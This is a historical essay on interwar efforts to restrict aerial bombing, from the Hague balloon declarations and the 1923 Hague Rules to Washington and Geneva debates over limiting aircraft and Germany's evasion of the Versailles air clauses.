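# Interwar attempts to restrict aerial bombing and their collapse in the Second World War

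## Aircraft, bombing and the law before 1922

Between the two world wars, governments tried several times to protect civilians from aerial bombing. Lawyers from six countries drafted a code of permitted targets in 1922 and 1923. Diplomats at Geneva later discussed abolishing bombers and controlling civil aviation, and in 1938 and 1939 political leaders publicly pledged not to bomb civilians. None of these efforts produced a binding treaty. After war broke out in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany refrained for some months from bombing one another's cities. The restraint did not last, and by 1945 air forces had burned whole cities.

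By 1919 it was already clear that military aircraft would be difficult to restrict. Aircraft had spread quickly, and well beyond the great powers. Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira (2020) recounts in *Governing from Above* that even before 1914, mercenary pilots had flown in the Balkan wars, France and Spain had bombed insurgents in Morocco, and the revolutionary Pancho Villa had hired aviators for his army in Mexico. There was also no clear line between military and civil aircraft. After the war, the United States Post Office carried mail in the DH-4, a wartime bomber. In his introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of the law of bombing, the US Navy captain J. O. Fisher argued that if the powers sank all their warplanes in the Atlantic, the nation with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air. Aircraft could also reach cities that distance had once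 protected. Royse observed that London had been safe from bombardment until the war simply because no cannon on the Continent could reach it.

A government that wanted to restrain bombing could propose a *use rule* or a *possession limit*. A use rule forbids certain uses of a technology but lets everyone keep it. Several powers agreed to one in 1899, when they promised not to drop explosives from balloons. A possession limit restricts who may own or build a technology, how much of it, or what kind. The victors imposed one on Germany in 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles denied it any military or naval air force.

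In war, no court can make the enemy obey either sort of rule. States may still keep a rule because of *reciprocity*, where each obeys on condition that the enemy does too. The balloon promise worked this way, because a state that had made it owed nothing to one that had not. A *reprisal* is a normally unlawful act that a state defends as a response to an earlier unlawful act by the enemy. British civilians were demanding reprisals when they called for raids on German towns because Germans had bombed theirs. The threat of reprisal may deter the first breach, but once one side has broken the rule, the other can cite reprisal as an excuse for the next breach.

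### The balloon declarations

The first rule restricting the use of weapons from the air predates the aeroplane. In 1899 twenty-six mostly European states met at The Hague, at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II, to discuss arms and the laws of war. Russia proposed a permanent ban on discharging projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by similar means". The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael warmly supported it, likening such attacks to treachery, and most delegates in the sub-commission agreed.

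About a week later Captain Crozier of the United States reopened the question. He argued that a permanent ban could not be justified because nobody had any experience of the weapon. He said that the balloons of the day might well hit harmless people along with soldiers, but that a perfected balloon might settle a battle by striking the critical point at the critical moment, which would be a humane result. He proposed a five-year ban instead. The Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, insisted on ten years at first, then gave way for the sake of unanimity.

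The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899) covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature". It bound the parties only in a war between themselves, and it ceased to bind them once a state outside the agreement joined either side. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, most of the ratifications took effect on 4 September 1900, and the ban expired exactly five years later.

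Royse argues that the powers accepted the ban because it took nothing useful from them. A free balloon goes where the wind takes it. When the Austrians tried to bomb Venice with small balloons in 1849, the wind carried them back over the Austrian lines, and hardly anyone tried again for the next fifty years. The delegates took care not to restrict anything that might work. The United States Army had given the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 towards a man-carrying flying machine, which Royse thinks probably had a good deal to do with Crozier's five-year limit. Russia's attempts at a steerable airship had failed while other countries' were beginning to succeed, which may explain why Russia wanted the ban to be permanent. From such cases Royse drew the general rule that no power in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage.

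The 1899 vote alone is limited evidence of governments' motives. Several delegates spoke about danger to civilians, and a ban on a useless weapon is little evidence of what they would have done about a useful one. The second Hague conference, in 1907, is better evidence. By then aeroplanes and airships flew, and governments had changed sides to suit their interests. Britain had opposed a permanent ban in 1899, but now argued for renewing the declaration because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. Russia had lost most of its fleet to Japan and opposed the ban it had first proposed. France and Germany had promising airships and did not want to give them up.

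The conference renewed the declaration by 28 votes to 8, this time until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. The UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) lists 27 signatories, including Britain and the United States. By early 1910 only eight states had ratified or acceded: Britain, the United States, China, the Netherlands, Bolivia, El Salvador, Haiti and Nicaragua. France, Germany, Russia, Japan and Italy never signed. The Japanese delegate, Keiroku Tsudzuki, had said at the conference that Japan gained nothing by promising some powers not to bomb them if it had to go on developing bombers against the rest.

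On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti threw four hand grenades from his aeroplane at oases near Tripoli, the first recorded bombing from an aeroplane. He seems to have hurt nobody. The Ottoman Empire had signed the declaration and Italy had not, so the *American Journal of International Law* concluded that Italy was free to bomb from the air so long as it obeyed the ordinary laws of war. The British government still held this position in 1923. When a member of Parliament named Leach asked why Britain did not refrain from bombing at least those enemies who had no aircraft, Sir Samuel Hoare replied that the declaration applied only to wars in which every belligerent was a party to it, that very few powers had ratified it, and that an enemy's lack of aircraft did not affect the right to bomb him (Hansard, 1923).

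### Article 25 and the undefended town

The 1907 conference also dealt with bombing in the general law of land warfare, and here the great powers did agree. Article 25 of the land war regulations already prohibited attacking or bombarding undefended towns, villages, dwellings and buildings. On a French proposal, the delegates unanimously added the words "by whatever means" to cover balloons and aircraft. The rule was permanent, and it treated a place as undefended if it offered no resistance.

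In land warfare the test made practical sense. An army that met no resistance could walk into a town, take what it wanted and destroy the arsenal, so shelling the place first would waste ammunition and lives. Alexander (2007), in *The Genesis of the Civilian*, stresses that this had little to do with civilians as such. People in an open town escaped bombardment because no violence was needed to take it. Many jurists held that a besieger could bombard all of a defended town, including houses, but had to spare hospitals, churches and similar buildings as far as possible. By the figures Royse quotes, the Prussian shelling of Strasbourg in 1870 destroyed 448 houses, killed or wounded 1,700 civilians and left 10,000 people homeless.

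The word "defended" was vague even in land warfare. The older test had been whether a town was fortified, which anyone could see. The conference of 1899 changed the test at Germany's urging, because field works and troops could now make an unfortified place hard to take, but it never defined the new term. Lawyers later disagreed about whether a few soldiers passing through, an empty barracks or a shell factory made a town defended.

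Aircraft removed the reason for testing whether a town was defended and made the test harder to apply. A pilot cannot occupy a town, so he has to bomb an arsenal there to destroy it, whether or not the town would resist an army on foot. He also could not easily tell from the air whether a place was defended. At Tripoli, it was unclear whether a few riflemen firing at the sky made a whole oasis "defended". A city two hundred miles behind the front could be called undefended because no troops held its streets, but then the rule protected even a munitions works. If the city was instead called defended because an army stood between it and the enemy, the rule protected nobody. Anti-aircraft guns added another difficulty, since a government that installed them to protect its people might make their town a lawful target. The American jurist James Garner concluded that applying the land warfare test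 to aircraft led to absurd results.

The naval rules of 1907 were a better model for aerial bombing. They let a warship shell military works, depots and war factories even in an undefended port, because ships often could not land men to destroy them. Aircraft were in much the same position. The rules drafted in 1923 built on this idea with their test of the *military objective*, a target whose destruction gives the attacker a clear military advantage.

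Lawyers had made one earlier attempt to set a standard for air warfare, at the 1911 meeting of the Institute of International Law, a private body of jurists. Some members wanted aircraft confined to observation, while others thought bombing might help weak states against strong ones. An amendment to forbid bombing lost by 15 votes to 9, and the Institute settled on a formula that permitted air warfare provided it exposed peaceful people to no greater danger than war on land or sea did. The limit therefore depended on the conduct of armies and navies, and it loosened as they put peaceful people in more danger.

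### The raids of the First World War

The bombing of cities began in the first month of the war, with a German raid on Antwerp. Some German officers had high hopes for attacks on Britain. Rear Admiral Paul Behncke, quoted in *London, Bombing of* (Castle, 2016), believed that raids on London's docks and the Admiralty might cause enough panic to make it doubtful that Britain could continue the war. The Kaiser reluctantly gave conditional approval for airship raids on Britain in January 1915, but did not allow attacks on London until May.

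Airships did most of the early bombing, but from 1917 the Germans relied on aeroplanes, mainly the twin-engined Gotha. The deadliest raid on Britain came in daylight on 13 June 1917, when about twenty Gothas reached London and killed 162 people, including 18 young children at a school in Poplar. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) cites official statistics published in January 1919 that put the British dead from all air raids at 1,413; Castle gives 1,394. Allied raids killed about 740 people in Germany, most of them civilians, and German aircraft killed about 275 civilians in Paris. These numbers were small for that war; by Jones's figures, the air-raid dead in Britain over four years equalled about three days of British military deaths on the Western Front.

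Germany made the traditional objection that Karlsruhe and other towns the Allies had bombed were open towns far from the fighting. Britain protested that the places bombed in England had no military purpose. Alexander points out that this objection was newer, and awkward for a country whose factories and workers were so plainly part of its war effort. Each government could therefore call the other's raids unlawful under the test it preferred, which was all it needed to justify its own raids as reprisals. Some jurists already listed reprisal among the possible grounds for bombarding an undefended town, though they marked it as doubtful, and the English lawyer T. E. Holland warned that so vague a principle might allow an army to lay waste to an entire territory.

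The German raids were supposed to make British civilians demand peace, but Castle writes that they clamoured for raids on German towns instead. By 1917 both sides could appeal to reprisal without agreeing on what Article 25 meant, because each could point to civilians the other had killed.

### The theory of the decisive air attack

Airmen drew much bolder conclusions from this experience than the casualty figures supported. The Italian officer Giulio Douhet had been thinking about bombing since 1912, when the general staff asked him for a report on aircraft in the Libyan war. Most observers then thought that aircraft were for scouting. Douhet's report mentioned that "others" considered high-altitude bombing their best use, a view he shared. In *The Command of the Air*, published in 1921, he developed this into a complete doctrine. He argued that bombers could pass over armies and strike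 directly at the enemy's cities, and that guns could not stop them and were a waste of resources. In his view the only defence was to attack, so a war would be decided by which population broke first.

British writers reached similar conclusions. Basil Liddell Hart, a former army captain, asked readers to picture London, Manchester, Birmingham and half a dozen other cities hit at the same time, with railways cut and riots in the slums. He doubted that the national will to resist could survive such an attack. J. F. C. Fuller, another soldier, thought that such a war might even be more humane, because the deaths of a few thousand men, women and children could spare the millions who would die in another trench war.

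In 1924 the British government set up a committee on air-raid precautions, which concluded that the "moral effect" of air attack, meaning its effect on people's nerve, would be out of all proportion to the physical damage. Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, expected general panic when the public found out what another war meant. Planners later arranged to bring some 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables into London, largely to control crowds trying to leave.

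The raids were mixed evidence that air attack could decide a war. They frightened people, and the scientist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that close to 300,000 Londoners sheltered in Underground stations on the worst nights. War production fell sharply around the time of an attack, and home defence kept sixteen squadrons away from the front. But no sustained public campaign to end the war appeared, and Jones finds that people adapted after an initial period of fear. A west London woman wrote to her brother at the front in October 1917 that she was past being nervous and worried only until the children were safe downstairs. Believers in the decisive attack could reply that the Germans had sent only a few dozen aircraft and that the next enemy would send hundreds. That may have been fair, but the theory then depended on a prediction about raids on a scale nobody had seen.

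Governments had to act on the unproven theory that no defence could stop a bomber. It gave them an urgent interest in rules that would keep bombers away, but it also implied that a state could protect itself only by having a bomber force large enough to frighten the enemy, a view that Stanley Baldwin would put to the House of Commons in 1932. Limits on possessing bombers threatened that force and, for the colonial powers, a weapon they already used against villages in territories they ruled. Rules restricting only the use of bombers let every state keep them, but in war such rules would depend on reciprocity. The theory gave each side a reason to doubt the other's word, since an enemy who believed that the first great blow could win the war had a strong motive to strike first.

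## The 1923 Hague Rules: what could be bombed, and why no state ratified them

The powers that met at Washington in November 1921 came mainly to limit their navies. The United States had suggested in its invitation that they might also control "new agencies of warfare" in the interest of humanity, and by February 1922 it had signed a treaty with Britain, France, Italy and Japan against poison gas and against using submarines to destroy merchant ships. But the delegates thought it impracticable to limit aircraft themselves, and they had too much other business to work out rules for using them.

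On 4 February 1922 the five powers therefore resolved to appoint a Commission of Jurists, with at most two members from each power. They asked it whether existing law covered the methods of attack and defence that had appeared since the Hague conference of 1907 and, if not, what to change. A second resolution excluded gas and submarines. The governments later limited the commission's work to aircraft and radio. According to one explanation, they left out tanks because these merely extended familiar ways of fighting. They also invited the Netherlands to take part as a sixth power.

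### The Commission of Jurists

The commission sat in the Peace Palace at The Hague from 11 December 1922 to 19 February 1923. Its elected president was John Bassett Moore, the American delegate and a judge of the new Permanent Court of International Justice. Moore's *Rules of Warfare: Aircraft and Radio* (1924) describes the negotiations in detail, though in it he was defending a text he had helped to write.

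Britain sent the diplomat Sir Rennell Rodd and the lawyer Sir Cecil Hurst, and France sent two law professors, Albert de Lapradelle and Jules Basdevant. The Italian, Japanese and Dutch members were diplomats and jurists. Neither Germany nor Soviet Russia took part. Most of the expert advisers were serving or retired officers, and the armed services had started work on the subject well before the first session. In September 1922, the US State Department warned Secretary of War Weeks that Britain, France and Italy had all made elaborate preparatory studies, apparently through people in or close to their military and naval establishments, and asked the American services to do the same (*The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of War (Weeks)*).

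Moore told the opening meeting that the commission was not really a diplomatic body. It would examine the subject and report its conclusions. Under the Washington resolution, the governments would then confer about whether to accept them, so the report itself would not bind any government.

### Articles 22 to 26

The commission's report started from the premise that no state aware of what aircraft could do would give up attacking an enemy where it could lawfully and usefully do so. The jurists therefore thought prohibitions were useless unless it was equally clear what an air force was allowed to attack. The five articles on bombing cover both prohibited and permitted attacks.

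Article 22 prohibited bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population", injuring non-combatants, or destroying private property of no military character. The commission reported no difficulty in agreeing on this. But the prohibition depended on the attacker's purpose, so it did not clearly cover a raid that terrified a city when the crews were aiming at its arsenal. Article 23 prohibited bombing a town to make it hand over supplies or money. The naval rules of 1907 let a warship shell a port that refused supplies the ship immediately needed, but the commission preferred to apply the stricter rule for armies to aircraft.

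Article 24 replaced the old test of whether a town was defended. Its first paragraph made bombing legitimate only against a military objective, defined as one whose destruction or injury would bring the attacker "a distinct military advantage". The International Committee of the Red Cross's online version, *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), has "obvious" instead of "distinct". The difference matters a little because an advantage can be distinct without being obvious.

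The second paragraph was a closed list. Crews could direct their bombs "exclusively" at the following:

- military forces
- military works
- military establishments or depots
- factories that were "important and well-known centers" for making arms, ammunition or "distinctively military supplies"
- lines of communication or transportation "used for military purposes"

The commission thought the article was clear enough without explanation, but it defined two of the terms. "Depots" meant supplies already in military hands and ready to go to the troops. "Distinctively military supplies" meant goods whose nature left no doubt that they were made for military purposes.

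A target had to satisfy both paragraphs. Destroying a power station might bring a distinct military advantage, but power stations were not on the list. Some armed services had wanted a much longer list. The US War Department's draft of 13 November 1922, forwarded in *The Acting Secretary of War (Wainwright) to the Secretary of State* (1922), included steel mills, iron foundries, gas works, power plants, aqueducts and the halls of the enemy's legislature. It also required attackers to take only "due care" to avoid hitting exempt objects nearby.

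The third and fourth paragraphs set different tests for places far from the land fighting and places near it. Outside the "immediate neighborhood of the operations of land forces", an air force could not bomb cities, towns, villages, dwellings or buildings as such. It could attack a listed objective inside a distant city, but its aircraft "must abstain from bombardment" if they could not do this "without the indiscriminate bombardment of the civilian population". Close to the land fighting, an air force could bomb the town itself if there was a reasonable presumption that enough troops had gathered there to justify it, taking account of the danger to civilians. This looser rule rested on an idea in the original American proposal, that most civilians would already have left a battle area or the army would have moved them out.

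The fifth paragraph made a state liable to pay compensation for injuries and damage its forces caused by violating the article. Several drafts had gone further and would have made airmen punishable as war criminals. *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* (Garner, 1924) records that the commission adopted no such rule, though the commission said in its report that states could punish offending airmen anyway. The Dutch wanted disputes over liability to go to the Permanent Court. The commission passed this proposal to the governments but left it out of the code, so no court would have been obliged to hear a bombed state's claim for compensation.

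Under Article 25, commanders had to spare hospitals, historic monuments and buildings devoted to worship, art, science or charity "as far as possible", provided nobody was using them for military purposes. By day, hospitals had to display a red cross visible to airmen, and the other buildings a large panel divided diagonally into black and white triangles. Lighting the marks at night was optional because experience had shown that the lights helped bombers find their way, so the director of a hospital near an arsenal would have had to choose between leaving the hospital's marks unseen and helping bombers navigate.

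Article 26, which came from an Italian proposal, is the only one of the five articles that provided for checking compliance. A state could draw a protected zone of up to 500 metres around a historic monument if it told the other powers in peacetime and kept all military activity out of the zone, including war work in factories and military traffic on railways. Three neutral representatives would inspect the zone. The commission noticed that in Venice or Florence the zones would overlap and might cover a large part of the city. Moore had urged his colleagues to give the lives of non-combatants at least as much consideration as they gave to inanimate objects, but the code provided no comparable zone for ordinary residential districts.

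### The rival drafts and the vote of 12 February

The delegates voted unanimously that an air force could attack troops, military works, arms depots and military lines of communication. They could not agree what bomber crews should do when one of these targets stood among houses, far from any battle.

The Dutch and the Japanese, who wanted the most protection, proposed to prohibit all bombing of towns and villages outside the immediate area of military operations, whatever the towns contained. The Italians would have allowed attacks on a list of objectives near such places, but only "on condition that no hurt is suffered by the civilian population". An airman who could not be sure of this would have had to turn back, and states could have tried commanders who disobeyed. The first American draft prohibited the bombing of cities beyond the combat area but left troops, railways, depots and war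 factories open to attack wherever they stood.

The British relied on the phrase "military objective", which, according to Moore, the Americans thought left too much to the individual commander. Hanke (1993), in *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare*, notes that the British draft contained a short list of objects that aircraft could bomb in any circumstances, and that an earlier British text, submitted at Washington, had a detailed list of examples. Moore's claim that the British made no attempt to define the phrase is therefore a little unfair. Moore describes no separate French scheme.

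A subcommittee under Hurst began work on 8 January but failed to find a text that a majority would support. When the full commission took up the matter on 12 February, an Italian draft and an American one remained. The American draft now used the British phrase, with a definition added. Moore's delegation had persuaded itself that the two drafts hardly differed except over railway stations, which the Italians listed as targets but readily agreed to remove. Moore thought a station as such had no more military value than a tourist agency. The Americans merged the texts, and Moore gave a short speech about protecting non-combatants. After nearly five hours of anxious consultation, the commission unanimously adopted Article 24 at 7:45 p.m.

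The two drafts differed more than Moore acknowledged. The Italian wording barred a crew from bombing if they expected to kill even one civilian, while the American wording barred only "indiscriminate bombardment", which might allow many deaths. The final article took much of its structure from the Italian draft, including the duty to abstain, and the commission's report credits that draft generously. But the article used the American wording to set how much danger to civilians was acceptable, the question that mattered most to people living beside factories.

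The commission reached no agreement on the right of aircraft to stop and search merchant ships, and Moore was rather proud of that. He distinguished a real meeting of minds from the sort of compromise in which "the divergence is veneered with a deft formula", which he said only bred future quarrels. The word "indiscriminate" may well have been such a formula. The commission did not define it, and did not say how far the "immediate neighborhood" of land operations extended. Royse, the historian of the law of bombing, thought that this neighborhood seemed to grow with the range of the guns.

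### Applying Article 24 to one city

Suppose a city ninety miles behind the front has a shell factory in the middle and, half a mile from the factory, a railway junction where troops are getting off trains. Several streets of houses lie between the two, and most of the people living there work at the factory. An enemy commander with bombers wants to obey Article 24.

Destroying an arms factory would clearly bring a military advantage, but the factory also has to be an "important and well-known" centre to be on the list. A famous arsenal meets that test, but a commander would have to judge whether a bicycle works that switched to shells last spring is important and well known, and to whom. For factories making other products, it is doubtful whether they fall into the listed category at all. Williams (1929), in *Legitimate Targets in Aërial Bombardment*, pointed out that almost every factory,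 whether it makes jam or steel, sends part of its output to an army. He supposed that the drafters had meant to exclude jam factories and include woollen mills making uniforms, but he could not see why soldiers needed clothing more than food.

If it is the arsenal, the commander may attack it unless he cannot do so without indiscriminately bombarding the people around it. *Indiscriminate bombing* is bombing that cannot or does not separate military objectives from the civilians nearby, and most of the difficulty comes from the difference between "cannot" and "does not". Elbridge Colby, a US Army captain who wrote about the rules in 1925, judged bombing by the crew's intent. He estimated that bombers at an advanced stage of training would miss a thirty-foot target by sixty yards on average. If five bombs in a hundred could be expected to hit, he thought the attacker was entitled to make the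 attack, wherever the other ninety-five fell. He observed that the article required airmen to direct their bombs exclusively at the objective but did not require the bombs to fall there.

On a stricter reading, a crew must abstain from attacking the factory if they know that ninety-five bombs in a hundred will land in the surrounding streets, because the attack would be indiscriminate bombardment. The text favours this reading, since the second paragraph already required crews to aim only at listed objectives. If that were enough, the duty to abstain in the third paragraph would add almost nothing. But as Garner saw, if airmen really had to confine their attacks to military objects, in many cases they could not bomb at all. The article also sets no minimum proportion of bombs that must hit the target for a raid to be lawful.

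A 1934 U.S. Naval Institute article proposed that in densely populated areas away from the fighting, crews be allowed to use only methods that kept the destruction within a fixed distance of the objective. It left the number of yards blank for experts to fill in.

The junction seems an easier case, because the list covers both the troops and the railway. But on a strict reading, once the troops have left, the line is no longer "used for military purposes" until the next military train. The U.S. Naval Institute article argued instead that the possibility of military use was enough in the case of New York's railway terminal and bridges.

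The second doubt is whether the junction is close enough to land operations for the looser fourth paragraph to apply. Detraining is arguably itself an operation of land forces. If so, the commander could bomb the part of the city around the junction, provided he presumed that enough troops were there. This reading seems strained, since the American idea behind the paragraph was of an area where armies were fighting each other. But it would have appealed to some soldiers. The War Department's draft had treated railways leading to the battle area as part of the combat zone for a hundred miles behind the enemy's lines, which would include this junction.

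The workers' houses are not on any list, and bombing them to kill the workers would also violate Article 22. Some jurists said that munitions workers lost their protection while at work and regained it when they went home, since they were then no different from anyone else. Garner doubted whether this distinction was sound, and it protects the workers less than it appears to. If a commander attacks the factory and most of his bombs hit the workers' streets, he gains a second military advantage, which he need never mention, because killing or exhausting the workers reduces the output of shells. An investigator examining the craters could not easily tell whether the bombers had aimed at the factory and missed or had aimed at the houses.

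### Why no state ratified the rules

The commission had written a report, not a treaty, so strictly there was nothing to ratify. The American delegation offered an outline of a convention that would have put the rules in force until July 1933. It deliberately left out the old clause that ended a promise as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the war, because that clause had made the balloon declaration worthless in 1914. Moore hoped that without the clause, the parties would ask an outside state to accept the rules before abandoning them. The commission did not take up the outline and said only that if the rules came into force, governments should review them after a few years.

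The British record after that is thin. In June 1924 a member of Parliament asked the government to publish the findings, and the Foreign Office minister Ponsonby suggested that he ask again after Whitsun (Hansard, 1924). He did, pointing out that other countries had already published them, and by 2 July the government had decided to publish the report (Hansard, 1924). In April 1927 another member asked Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin to propose stricter rules for air warfare, since the disarmament talks at Geneva were dealing only with the size of armaments. Baldwin mentioned the Hague code but proposed no action on it, replying that raising such intricate problems would complicate the talks and probably slow disarmament (Hansard, 1927).

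The most direct explanation came three years later, when Commander Bellairs asked what steps the government had taken to ratify the rules. Montague, the Under-Secretary of State for Air, answered that Britain had taken none because it had not been possible to get all the powers concerned to agree (Hansard, 1930). He did not say which powers had refused or what they had objected to. Arthur Harris, who later led the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, was no more specific in a June 1936 paper quoted by Hanke. He wrote that the rules had never won international acceptance and had been "violently opposed".

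The positions of the other powers are clearer for the winter of 1922–23 than for later years. The Americans wanted a convention and had drafted one. The Dutch and Japanese had asked for a wider prohibition, and according to the report, some unnamed delegations regretted not getting one. All six powers voted for Article 24. These positions don't show which government or governments later blocked agreement.

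Britain's view of the rules changed with the circumstances. Hanke cites an Air Ministry note of July 1932 in favour of adopting them, and another British note that October proposing to accept them as a basis for further work. By March 1938 the Committee of Imperial Defence worried that Britain would be in grave danger if it relied on any international restriction on air action that an enemy could easily break. Better drafting of Article 24 would not have removed this doubt about whether an enemy would obey the rules.

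Explanations that go beyond these documents are inferences. One German writer blamed malice. J. M. Spaight, a British air lawyer who had been the Air Ministry's adviser at The Hague, was among those who suggested that governments and lawyers had become so absorbed in preventing war that they neglected the rules for fighting it. Baldwin's 1927 answer fits this account, since he put disarmament first, but he may also have found disarmament a convenient reason for leaving the code alone.

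Another explanation is that states with air forces refused to restrict how they could use them. This agrees with the premise of the commission's report and with Royse's view that powers do not give up effective weapons to their own disadvantage. The Air Ministry's support for the rules in 1932 is some evidence against this explanation. But governments at Geneva were by then discussing the abolition of bombers, and an air force might well have preferred a code that let it keep them.

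### Whether the rules enabled bombing

Some critics thought that adopting the rules would do harm. Williams called them "a halfway measure, worse than useless", because they would give legal cover to acts that a belligerent might otherwise have hesitated to commit. Colby, who favoured air power, largely agreed about the effect but did not object to it. He expected a commander to order raids that would cut production, kill workers and lower morale, while speaking only of military objectives and citing the rules as his justification. Garner admitted that the code left airmen to judge their own attacks and that they might interpret their rights broadly. He still thought it better than no rules, since it might have some deterrent effect.

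The code loosened the law if a city far behind the front counted as undefended under the old test, because Article 24 newly allowed attackers to bomb its arsenal. If the city counted as defended, the code tightened the law by protecting everything except the listed objectives. In any case, air forces had already acted during the First World War as if they had the permission that Williams feared.

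Defenders of the code could also argue that a total ban was not available. Only three of the six powers at The Hague were parties to the balloon declaration of 1907, and the commission's report concluded that even if states renewed it, nobody could be confident that it would apply when a war broke out. This is a good reply to anyone who wanted to ban bombing outright, but a weaker defence of Article 24, because there were other choices. The Dutch and Japanese proposal would have let armies bomb near the front but not distant towns, and the Italian draft would have prohibited any raid that was going to hurt civilians. Three of the six delegations therefore began by asking for more protection than the commission gave. A stricter text, however, might have been even harder to turn into a treaty than the one the commission produced, which no state ratified.

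The criticism is stronger when applied to the bombing then under way. In October 1922, two months before the commission met, the Royal Air Force took charge of controlling Iraq, where it used *police bombing*, in which a colonial power bombs a territory it rules to control the population. Article 24 did not exempt this by name, but it dealt with "belligerent" states, and the discussion around it drew almost entirely on raids in Europe. Colby argued in 1927 that the laws of war did not have to apply to peoples of what he called a different civilization. Villagers in Iraq could have expected little protection from the code even if every power had ratified it.

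The code was a draft with no legal force, but officials could still quote it. Hanke cites a planning paper in which British planners argued that Article 24 covered their proposed attacks on German war industry, and that international law therefore authorised the plan. They cited the article's first paragraph, which allows attacks on anything whose destruction brings a distinct military advantage, rather than the second, which limits attacks to a closed list of targets.

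## Limiting the aircraft themselves: civil aviation and the disarmament talks, 1921 to 1934

The Hague code let every state keep its bombers and regulated what crews could do with them. Governments also considered taking the bombers away, first at Washington in 1921 and again at Geneva from 1932 to 1934. Limiting possession is attractive because the limit takes effect mostly in peacetime, when inspectors can still visit airfields, whereas a promise not to bomb has to hold in the first desperate week of a war. But a limit protects nobody unless a state without military aircraft is unable to bomb. Civil aviation made this doubtful because of its *convertibility*, the ease with which a state can put civil aircraft, factories and crews to military use.

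### Battleships and aircraft at Washington

The Washington conference gave the question to a subcommittee of air experts from the five main naval powers. Their report, which the American journal Aviation (1922) printed, covered the limitation of aircraft "as to Numbers, Character and Use". According to a summary in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News, *Air Forces* (1921), the experts could not recommend how many military aeroplanes a nation should have, because they thought it impossible to limit the number of peacetime aeroplanes that a state could easily convert for war. They also thought that five powers could not settle rules for using aircraft and should leave this to a wider conference. Airships were the only aircraft they believed states could limit, perhaps because airships were very large and needed equally large sheds.

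If two neighbouring countries each agreed to keep a hundred bombers, but one also had three hundred mail and passenger aeroplanes that mechanics could fit with bomb racks in a few days, the two would not be equal. An effective agreement would have to limit civil aircraft too, and no government wanted to hold back an industry that had barely started.

The same conference did limit battleships. Salmond (1922), who represented New Zealand there, reported the figures to his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. The five powers kept 70 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and agreed on ceilings that their fleets would reach as they replaced old ships.

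| | Tonnage kept in 1922 | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 |

The United States gave up 30 ships totalling 845,740 tons, including 15 unfinished ones on which it had already spent $332 million. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

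A battleship took years to build, had no civil use and was very hard to hide. Merchant ships could be converted for war, so the naval treaty prohibited preparing them for armament in peacetime, except by stiffening their decks for 6-inch guns. But an armed liner could not fight a battleship, so a little cheating would not upset the naval balance. An airliner carrying bombs, however, could do much the same damage to a city as a bomber.

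Convertibility only partly explains the Washington result. In December 1921 *Limiting War Weapons*, a press report from the conference, gave the British view that commercial aeroplanes could be useful in war, whereas submarines had no peaceful commercial use. Yet the powers could not agree on any limit to the number or size of submarines, which should have been easy to limit by that reasoning. Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to hunt them. Money probably mattered as much as the nature of the weapon. The next British battleships would have cost about £10 million each, and Salmond thought the treaty's main purpose was to save that expense. Aircraft were cheap, so governments had less reason to stop competing in them.

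Salmond regretted that the conference had not limited aircraft, which he considered the most formidable future threat to the battleships it had restricted.

Air strength was also hard to measure, because aircraft had no unit comparable to tonnage, which gave a rough guide to the strength of a battle fleet. By 1927 a commission was preparing for a general disarmament conference at Geneva. A cabled press report, *Question of Limitation*, described its discussion of a Swedish proposal to limit both the number of aircraft and their total horsepower. Under a limit on numbers alone, each state would build the largest bombers it could, while a limit on horsepower alone would lead states to build many small aircraft.

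### Germany under the air clauses

Germany could not refuse limits on its aircraft. The Treaty of Versailles denied it an air force and made it hand over its military aircraft and engines. It also banned Germany from making or importing any aircraft for six months after the treaty came into force in January 1920. The Allies extended that ban until May 1922 because they were not satisfied that Germany had surrendered everything.

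The treaty did not prohibit civil flying, so when the factories reopened the Allies needed a way to tell civil aircraft from military ones. They issued nine rules, based mainly on performance. An aeroplane counted as military if it could fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour at 2,000 metres, climb above 4,000 metres or carry more than 600 kilograms, including the crew. A single-seater counted as military if its engine had more than 60 horsepower. Another rule limited range by restricting fuel.

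These rules were right to target performance, because an aircraft without speed, height, range and lifting power makes a poor bomber whatever equipment is added to it. But airliners need the same qualities, so the Allies could keep German aircraft harmless only by keeping them commercially backward. The limits became more severe each year as ordinary airliners elsewhere improved.

German firms responded by building abroad. Junkers opened a factory near Moscow, Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Rohrbach set up in Copenhagen. Germany also retaliated after regaining control of its airspace in January 1923, by refusing passage to foreign aircraft that exceeded the limits the Allies had set for German ones. This affected French airlines, which wanted to cross Germany to reach Prague and Warsaw.

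In May 1926 the Allies gave up the performance limits in an agreement signed in Paris. Germany still could not have military aircraft, and the agreement restricted public money for sport flying and the number of soldiers who could learn to fly. But German companies could now build civil aircraft as large and fast as they liked. Early in 1927 the last Allied arms inspectors left Germany.

Germany had already begun to evade the ban. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, notes that French intelligence knew before the Geneva conference opened that German pilots were training in the Soviet Union. The German army had run a secret flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, since 1925. At home, the state subsidised the airline Luft Hansa, founded in 1926, and the airline pilots' school also trained men for the future air force. Gliding and flying clubs taught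 thousands of young Germans to fly. After Hitler came to power in 1933, the government merged the clubs into a national air sports association, which gave the air force further cover as it grew. The three-engined Junkers 52, a successful airliner, also served as one of the air force's first bombers.

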